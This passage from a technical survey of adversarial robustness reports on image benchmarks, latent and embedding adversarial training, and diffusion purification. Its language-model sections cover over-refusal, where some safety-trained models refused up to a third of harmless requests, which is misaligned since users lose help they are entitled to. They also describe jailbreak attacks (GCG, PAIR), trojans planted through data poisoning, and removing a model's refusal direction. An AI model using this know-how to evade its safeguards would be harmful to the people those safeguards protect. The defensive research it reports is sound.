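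The human figure agrees closely with the predicted ceiling, but this is weak evidence that both have the same cause. Only three team members were tested, and the attacks did not target human vision. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is supposed to preserve the true label, but on images of 32 by 32 pixels it sometimes does not, so these images account for part of the remaining gap between the networks and perfect accuracy.

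### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all tested with AutoAttack, with that of ordinary networks. The last column below shows the average drop in clean accuracy across the robust networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Average clean accuracy lost |
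|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

The newest network in this collection dates from 2024, but Bunzel's study appeared in July 2026. Independently tested robustness on these benchmarks seems to have changed little in between, or researchers have stopped submitting to the leaderboard.

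All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step applied after training that replaces any activation close to its channel's average with that average. This removes an attacker's small changes to such activations, much as the thresholds do in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. But the step is flat in the middle and jumps at the edges, which can also hide gradients, as winner-take-all layers do. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack should catch the worst cases, but it was not designed for this step. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks first. That network's 73.71% is therefore the safer figure for what training alone has achieved, and the leader's extra 1.6 points need an adaptive test.

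The loss of clean accuracy is also only approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from papers and public collections, where training recipes vary. He also compared the ten most robust networks on each test with the best ordinary network of any design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ test and 13.1 points lower on ImageNet.

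### Training on several norms

All these networks trained for one norm. A defender who expects attacks in several norms can run a separate search for each norm $p$, with its own perturbation set $\mathcal{S}_p$, and combine the losses. Average training minimises the mean of the losses, while worst-case training minimises only the largest:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{p}\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

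The average loss across norms can fall because the network improves against the easier norm, even if it gets worse against the harder one. The maximum loss falls only if the network improves against the harder norm. Training on either loss requires running an attack for every norm at every step. Alternating schemes use one norm per batch, so they take about as long as ordinary adversarial training.

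Wang and colleagues compared examples of each on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of both norms | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| Worst case (MSD) | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| Random choice of norm (E-AT) | 72.7% | 35.0% | 55.7% |
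| Generalist, two learners | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Generalist, three learners | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

Averaging gained 4.4 points against $\ell_2$ attacks and lost 4.9 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. MSD, which uses the most damaging norm at each step of the attack, lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy but improved accuracy against both attacks. Oddly, it beat $\ell_\infty$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which suggests that the baseline was weaker than it could have been. The comparison is probably unfair to E-AT, which alternates between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because there was no $\ell_1$ test.

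Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score, which is the mean of the two robust accuracies. If an attacker can choose the norm, the relevant measure is the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, which cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies. For the two-learner Generalist, the reported union is 55.7%, but this share is at most 46.2%.

### Merging separately trained learners

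The Generalist networks in the table come from Wang and colleagues' own method, which gives each goal its own network. In the two-learner version, one network trains only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the other only on $\ell_2$ attacks, each with its own learning rate if necessary. The three-learner version adds a network that trains on clean images. After every batch, the method updates a global network with weights $\theta_g$ by a small step towards a weighted mix of the learners:

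$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\sum_a \gamma_a \theta_a, \qquad \sum_a \gamma_a = 1.$$

The learners train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the method periodically copies the global weights back into all of them, because averaging two good networks can produce a bad one if their weights have drifted far apart. The user keeps only the global network after training, so prediction takes no more compute than with a single network, although training requires compute for every learner.

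With a larger network, WRN-32-10, the two-learner version reached 53.3% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 68.1% against $\ell_2$ attacks, compared with 46.7% and 67.1% for MSD. Some of this gain may come from averaging the weights over time, which other strong methods also use, including that of Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues prove that lower error for the individual learners tightens a bound on the global network's error, but the proof assumes convex losses, and a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights.

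The gains are also smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, the two-learner version raised robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and from 57.3% to 59.0% against $\ell_2$ attacks. Clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 64.9%.

Designers can also combine the outputs of separate networks instead of their weights. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, mixes the predictions of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy of about 95.2% is the highest of any robust CIFAR-10 entry in the $\ell_\infty$ test in Bunzel's collection. The best ordinary network scores 4.3 points higher.

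## Training against noise in the hidden layers

Adversarial training on inputs, even with several norms, prepares a network only for the types of changes its designer listed. Another approach is to perturb the hidden activations during training. Different changes to an input, such as pixel noise and blur, may shift a hidden layer's activations in similar ways, so training the network to resist those shifts might also protect it against changes the designer didn't list.

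### The objective and the covering argument

Split the network at a chosen layer into $f$, which computes that layer's activations from the input, and $g$, which computes the prediction from those activations. Latent adversarial training then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\| \le \rho} \ell\big(g(f(x) + r),\, y\big)\right].$$

For each batch, the algorithm works like this:

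1. Run the clean inputs up to the chosen layer.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to find the change $r$, no larger than the radius $\rho$, that most raises the loss.
3. Add $r$ to the activations and update the weights of $f$ and $g$ to lower the resulting loss.

At test time, the network runs without added noise. The search in step 2 needs gradients only through $g$, so it takes less computation when the chosen layer is deeper.

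The argument for this method starts from the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$. An input change of size $\epsilon$ moves the activations by at most $L\epsilon$. A ball of radius $L\epsilon$ around $f(x)$ therefore contains every activation that such a change can produce, and

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x+\delta)), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|r\| \le L\epsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x)+r), y\big).$$

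If the right-hand side is low enough, no input change within the budget can fool the network. The ball also covers input changes with no norm bound, such as blur, if they move the activations by no more than its radius. This is the main advantage for a defender who doesn't know what kind of noise to expect.

However, the ball also contains activations that no input produces. The layer in the earlier example has 1,000 dimensions, with stretch factors of 10 in ten directions and 0.5 in the other 990. An input change of size $\epsilon$ can therefore move the activations by $10\epsilon$ in the first ten directions but by only $0.5\epsilon$ in the rest. The ball needs a radius of $10\epsilon$ to cover the largest movements, so in 990 directions the network has to withstand movements up to 20 times larger than an input change of this size can cause. This can use up capacity and lower clean accuracy.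 *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) clips the perturbed activations to the range of values found in the current batch, which rules out some impossible values but still allows combinations of values that no input produces.

The argument also gives little help in setting the radius for a deep network. With the earlier Lipschitz bound of 117 and an input change of length 1.74, the radius would be about 204. Researchers instead choose the radius by trial, and so lose the guarantee. The effect of a fixed radius $r$ also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the effect of $r$. Training can therefore lower the latent loss without making the network more robust to input changes.

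### Adversarial noise propagation in image networks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, perturbed several layers at once. If $z_m$ is the activation of layer $m$, the next layer receives $z_m + r_m$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $r_m$ equals its gradient with respect to $z_m$, which ordinary training computes anyway. The method runs each batch through the network $k$ times and updates both the weights and the noise in every round:

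$$r_m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, r_m + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\frac{\nabla_{z_m} \ell}{\|\nabla_{z_m} \ell\|_p}.$$

$\varepsilon$ sets the size of the noise and $\eta$ controls how quickly old noise fades. The noise gradients require no extra computation, but repeating the rounds adds computation unless training uses fewer batches.

The table shows results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255. The last two columns show scores on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, scaled so that the ordinary network scores 100. "Corruption error" is the average error on these images, and "flips" measures how often the prediction changes between successive frames of a noisy sequence. Lower is better for both.

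| Training | Clean accuracy | Five-step attack | PGD | Corruption error | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.1% | 41.9% | 41.4% | 98.1 | 121.8 |
| Noise propagation | 91.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% | 75.7 | 79.2 |

Noise propagation kept nearly all the clean accuracy and was slightly more accurate than adversarial training under the five-step attack. Under PGD, though, it lost another 14.6 points, while adversarial training lost 0.5. A longer attack might lower noise propagation's robust accuracy further.

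The corruption results are more encouraging for an agnostic defender, because the training included none of these corruptions. Adversarial training barely reduced the corruption error and made predictions less stable between frames. Training on images with Gaussian noise raised the corruption error to 117.2.

In Liu and colleagues' own tests, adding noise propagation raised accuracy under PGD attack from 41.4% to 44.3% for adversarial training and from 47.6% to 49.8% for TRADES. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 percentage points in both cases.

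### Failures that developers did not foresee

Casper and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that developers miss before release, rather than stop an attacker who can edit activations. These failures include trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The researchers planted trojans by poisoning the training data, then fine-tuned each model on clean data with latent adversarial training, input or embedding perturbations, or random latent noise of the same size as the adversarial noise.

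For images, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training. Latent training gave the best robust accuracy at every level of clean accuracy. They summarised each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training on inputs did, both for the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch of pixels. For trojans triggered by natural features, the difference was only 1.5%. Most of the networks trained on input perturbations became less robust to the unseen attacks.

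But they chose the layer by testing several for high clean and robust performance. If those tests used the same 18 attacks, the attacks were not entirely unseen.

The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. For DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to detect descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the area by about 1% more than embedding perturbations, on both human-written attacks and trojans. Two experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, a conversational model, with the same eight trojans planted in it but different fine-tuning data. Latent training removed the trojans better in one experiment and worse in the other. Some settings of every method, including latent training, strengthened the trojans.

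### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called its embedding. Searching for harmful text is slow because tokens can't change gradually, but PGD works on embeddings because they can. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) needs 20 passes through the model to compute one embedding perturbation. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attacks in real text, needs 2,570 passes.

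The CAT method looks for a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. A variant, CAPO, replaces those conversations with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

They tested five models on 40 harmful requests, using automated jailbreak attacks that were not used in training. These attacks try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The table shows how the success rates of two of them, GCG and PAIR, changed, along with two measures of usefulness. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten, and the last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

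| Model and method | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
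| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

The gains seem to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without them, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. Protection carried over well to GCG but unevenly to PAIR. The sample is also small. A model that fails on 7% of requests would still show no failures in a sample of 40 about one time in twenty.

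Every trained model lost some conversational quality. Phi-3-mini trained with CAT refused about a third of the harmless requests, and a model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. Common benchmarks had not revealed this problem because they leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat.

The covering argument does not explain why training on embeddings protects against attacks in real text. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the ball's radius was 0.05 times the average length of an embedding. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, about 28 times the radius. Replacing a token would therefore usually take the input far outside the ball.

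Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding perturbations and its loss under GCG, but their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models to calculate it. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt to look for an explanation.

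Other methods again include some real text. *MixAT* (2025), for example, combines embedding perturbations with attacks on tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT improves on embedding perturbations alone and takes about as long to run.

### Targeting a known kind of failure

The latent search described so far only pushes the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead searched for activations that produce a particular bad answer $\tilde y$:

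$$r^\star = \arg\min_{\|r\| \le \rho} \ell\big(g(f(x)+r),\, \tilde y\big).$$

They then trained the model to give a safe answer despite $r^\star$. They applied the perturbations only at the prompt's positions, in four layers spread through the network. For jailbreaks, they combined this with refusal training (fine-tuning on examples of refusals) and embedding perturbations. The table shows failure rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the highest rate across six tests, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

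| Training | GCG | PAIR | Highest of six tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, though it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the perturbations reduced the remaining failures, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and required nine times as many passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test embedding perturbations alone on this model, so it is unclear from these figures how much the hidden-layer noise contributed. They also found prompts by hand that still defeated the trained model.

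Sheshadri and colleagues' trojan experiments better isolate the effect of the latent perturbations. They took five language models with planted triggers and fine-tuned them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A separate model then scored each model's answers when its trigger was present, giving safer answers higher scores. For one model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.7. Latent perturbations worked for all five models, and MMLU scores were less than one point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. These results are much clearer than those Casper and colleagues got with untargeted perturbations. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what bad behaviour they wanted to remove, so a defender using their method would need some idea of the failure, though not the trigger.

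They also used latent perturbations when training models to forget hazardous knowledge. Retraining on two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without the perturbations and 59.9% in models trained with them. The perturbations therefore made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it remained in the models.

### Simulating the loss of refusal

A more specific method uses the refusal direction, the direction in each layer along which activations for harmful and harmless requests differ on average. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak weakened the signal along this direction, and that restoring that signal stopped nearly all of them.

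During training, ReFAT takes some harmful requests, removes the hidden-layer direction that marks them as harmful, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates this direction every four steps because training changes it. ReFAT does not have to search for a perturbation, so it adds only half a forward pass per step.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing this signal is close to the worst possible change to the activations. Their evidence is that the refusal direction did more harm than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. This is weak evidence, because random directions usually do very little.

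They compared ReFAT with other methods on Llama-3-8B, using 400 harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had released the latent-trained model, so the comparison is also an outside test of their work. The first three columns are failure rates.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 6.85 |
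| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 |
| Targeted latent perturbations | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 |

Latent training removed 67% of GCG failures and 31% of PAIR failures here, compared with 95% and 63% in its designers' own tests. The two groups used different requests and automated judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but in both sets of tests the protection carried over much better to GCG than to PAIR.

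*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) suggests that perturbing deeper layers protects against a wider range of manipulation than perturbing embeddings alone. The third column does not support this, because the latent-trained model failed more often than the embedding-trained one when the refusal direction was missing. But the two models had different training data, so the choice of method may not explain the difference.

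ReFAT's 10.4% in that column is also less impressive than it looks, because the test removes almost the same signal that training had removed. GCG and PAIR are fairer tests of unseen attacks, and ReFAT did well on both. On Mistral-7B, it cut the failure rate from 63.5% to 16.6% under GCG and from 69.7% to 21.8% under PAIR, while the model's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.02 to 6.94. On Gemma-7B, the failure rate fell from 61.4% to 11.6% under GCG and from 38.4% to 8.8% under PAIR. Some of the remaining failures involved other languages or informal English, unlike the text used to calculate the refusal direction.

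### Choosing the layer and the radius

Researchers disagree about where to put the noise. Liu and colleagues got the best results by adding noise to the first four layers of VGG-16, and when they added it to one layer at a time, deeper layers helped less. They point out that early noise passes through more of the network, so it can have a larger effect on the output. But their theorem gives only an upper bound on that effect, and they say the reason early layers work better remains unclear. They also compared layers using only a one-step attack, which is a weak test.

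Casper and colleagues instead perturbed a ResNet-50 after its last convolutional block. Beyond that point, the network only averages over positions and applies a linear output layer. Ignoring the clipping, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of radius $\rho$ can therefore reduce the lead of class $y$ over class $k$ by exactly

$$\rho\,\|v_y - v_k\|_2,$$

where $v_c$ is the gradient of class $c$'s score with respect to the perturbed activations. Training against this perturbation amounts to asking for a larger lead. It doesn't directly require the earlier layers to be stable, and the network can partly satisfy it by making its activations larger. Yet this network did better on the unseen attacks than networks trained on input perturbations, which the covering argument does not explain.

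In language models, Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers than by perturbing one. In principle, an early layer allows a tighter ball, because fewer layers before it can stretch a change to the input. A later layer may respond similarly to a wider range of input changes, but fewer layers after it can learn to resist the noise.

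The radius also involves a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different radii and different penalties for drifting from the original model. The results ranged from a model that was robust but useless to one that was slightly more useful than the original but less robust. Casper and colleagues tried adjusting the radius to each neuron's range but saw no clear benefit, and they say there is no principled way to choose it.

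In practice, designers choose both settings by training several models and comparing how well they withstand attacks. These comparisons require known attacks, so a method meant for unknown attacks still depends partly on which attacks its designers tested.

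## Removing noise from the input with a diffusion model

A test-time purifier is usually a generative model that has learned what clean images look like. In 2022, one built on a diffusion model appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Better attacks have since cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a third, and much of the remaining accuracy seems to come from randomness rather than cleaning.

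### Purifiers before diffusion models

PixelDefend, from 2018, used an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and changed the input's pixels to nearby values that the model gave a higher probability. Defense-GAN, from the same year, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a short code into an image. Defense-GAN searched for the code whose image was closest to the input, then gave that image to the classifier. If the generator can produce only clean images, its output cannot contain the perturbation. Later purifiers used energy-based models, which score how natural an image is, and changed the input step by step to improve its score.

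These methods did badly against attackers who knew about them. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) list CIFAR-10 results under an attack that averages over the purifier's randomness and treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy and an energy-based purifier kept 54.9%. They also tried the idea behind Defense-GAN with a much stronger generator, StyleGAN2, for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Searching for the best latent code gave 97.76% accuracy on clean images but 10.80% under attack. They blame the generators, because GANs tend to leave out part of the data and energy-based models produce poor images.

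### DiffPure step by step

Nie and colleagues' own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model trained on clean images and works like this:

1. Choose a time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). For CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues chose 0.1.
2. Shrink the input $x_a$ slightly and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, which gives $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$. The factor $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows.
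3. Run the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0 in small steps of length $\eta$.
4. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

Each reverse step computes

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\eta\,\big[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\eta}\;\varepsilon',$$

where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise at time $t$. The score $s_\theta(x,t)$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable. The last term is fresh random noise, so the purifier is random in both directions. With steps of 0.001, one prediction at $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 passes through the diffusion model.

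*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes adding noise as a way to submerge the perturbation. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the image. Nie and colleagues found that stronger perturbations needed more noise, and so a larger $t^*$. Although DiffPure does not require a model of the attack, its designer still has to guess how strong the attack will be.

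### What the theorem proves

Nie and colleagues justified the noising step with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and let $q_t$ be the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[\|\nabla \log p_t - \nabla \log q_t\|_2^2\right] \le 0.$$

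The expectation is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Adding more noise therefore always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together.

The theorem does not give the divergence between the clean and adversarial distributions at $t^* = 0.1$. At $t = 1$, the divergence is close to zero, but almost nothing remains of either image to classify. The theorem also does not account for labels. A purifier that replaced every input with a random clean photograph would match the clean distribution perfectly but be useless for classification. In principle, an attack could make the purifier turn cats into dogs and dogs into cats without changing the overall distribution.

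The forward noise may not be necessary. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports that DiffPure became more robust when it skipped the forward step and ran only the reverse process, which adds its own noise.

### One pair of images

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the usual schedule as 1,000 steps, with the variance added per step rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After the first 100 steps, $\alpha$ is about 0.897, so the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.897} \approx 0.32$. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, which doubles the adversarial budget of 8/255 to about 0.063. The standard deviation of the added noise is therefore about five times the budget.

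Take a clean CIFAR-10 image and a copy in which an attacker has moved all 3,072 values by the full budget. Step 2 shrinks the difference to 0.059 per value, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Nobody could detect the change by looking at one value. But the differences add up along the perturbation's own direction, where the two images are

$$0.059 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.3$$

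apart. The noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the shift is about ten standard deviations. Someone who had both originals could tell from the noisy version which one it came from, with less than one error in a million. The theorem holds for this pair, since the divergence has fallen from infinity to about 53, but the perturbation is still plainly there.

The reverse process therefore has to remove the perturbation, and it does not have the original for comparison. Nie and colleagues work out a one-dimensional example with Gaussian data, which shows what an ideal reverse process would do. If clean images vary along some direction with a standard deviation of $s$, the share of a perturbation in that direction that survives purification is, on average,

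$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{1 - \alpha + \alpha s^2}.$$

About 8% of the perturbation remains when $s = 0.1$, and about 90% remains when $s = 1$. An ideal purifier removes changes that would be unusual in a clean image and keeps those that look like normal variation.

This fits the results for attackers who ignore the purifier. Panda and Roy had found that attacks on an ordinary network mostly use directions in which natural images vary little. When Nie and colleagues computed perturbations on the classifier alone, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, but with DiffPure it was 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. An attacker who knows about the purifier can look for directions that the purifier doesn't remove.

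A second theorem puts an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound's first term is the full length of the perturbation, and its other terms grow with $t^*$, so it cannot show that purification removes any of the perturbation. In this example, even without the term that depends on the score, the bound is about nine times the perturbation's length.

### The original results

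With an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data reached 65.24% under attack on those images. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 40.93% for DiffPure and 37.89% for the best adversarially trained network.

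The results on several kinds of attack are more relevant to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. The spatial attack in this table shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Perceptual training uses perturbations that are small according to a learned measure of visual similarity.

| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
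| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training, spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.125$ | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

With one setting and no training on attacks, DiffPure did better against each attack than networks trained against that attack. If these results had held up, DiffPure would have come close to solving the problem of defending against attacks whose norm is not known in advance.

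To account for gradient masking, Nie and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 random draws and also ran the gradient-free Square Attack, which left 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took the second result as evidence that DiffPure does not depend on masking. This evidence is weak because random outputs can make Square Attack less effective, as may have happened with Preble and colleagues' noisy networks.

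Another of their tests suggested a different explanation. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one based on the same diffusion model, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

### Better gradients

Computing a gradient through 100 reverse steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

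Lee and Kim computed the attack's gradients by replacing the full denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The surrogate is short enough to differentiate directly, and its gradients, though approximate, were much more effective for the attacker. Under PGD with averaged gradients, DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the surrogate. The purifier and the type of attack were the same, so most of that difference came from the adjoint method's poor gradients.

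The choice of attack also affected the measured accuracy. With the better gradients, accuracy was still 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. Treating the purifier as a function that changes nothing had broken simpler purifiers, but here it left accuracy at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this shortcut fails because a diffusion purifier makes large, structured changes even to a clean image, whereas blurring and JPEG compression return something close to their input.

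Other purifiers lost more accuracy when the attack used direct gradients instead of the shortcut. The guided version from 2022 dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%, and an earlier purifier built on a score model dropped from 66.91% to 33.48%.

Two other groups reported similar figures for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests insufficient and computed gradients through the whole purification process, recalculating intermediate results to save memory. It reports 45.83% robust accuracy for a 100-step version. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 69.04% when the attack used a gradient from one random draw per step, and 55.96% when it averaged gradients over ten draws. A longer attack lowered accuracy further, to 48.93%.

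| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim: AutoAttack, surrogate | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, surrogate | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*: PGD, whole process | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues: PGD, 20 steps, 1 draw | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues: PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 55.96% |
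| Liu and colleagues: PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.93% |

The lowest figures from the three groups differ by at most about three points, so 46% to 49% is a reasonable estimate of DiffPure's accuracy under attacks of this type. This is far below the 65.24% that adversarial training had reached by 2022 with the same architecture, but it is still a large gain for an ordinary classifier, which has 0% robust accuracy without the purifier.

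Nie and colleagues had already averaged over 20 random draws, so a lack of averaging does not explain the original 70.64%. Averaging matters a great deal, as the figures from Liu and colleagues show, but it cannot make up for bad gradients.

*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers which add only a little noise are especially vulnerable, and that a moderate amount works best. It attributes this partly to gradients being easier to compute through a short diffusion process. This is worrying because a defence that relies on gradients being hard to compute may fail against an attack that computes them better.

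### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

Liu and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model against an attacker who knew the exact random numbers the purifier would use. Accuracy was 47.27% under the usual attack, 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise in the forward step, 35.25% when the attacker knew the noise in the reverse steps, and 16.80% when the attacker knew both.

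Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a deterministic reverse process, so only the forward step was random. This version lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. If that noise protected the classifier by washing out the perturbation, it should have worked even when the attacker knew it. They conclude that the purifier mainly keeps the attacker from finding the most harmful direction and is weak at removing perturbations.

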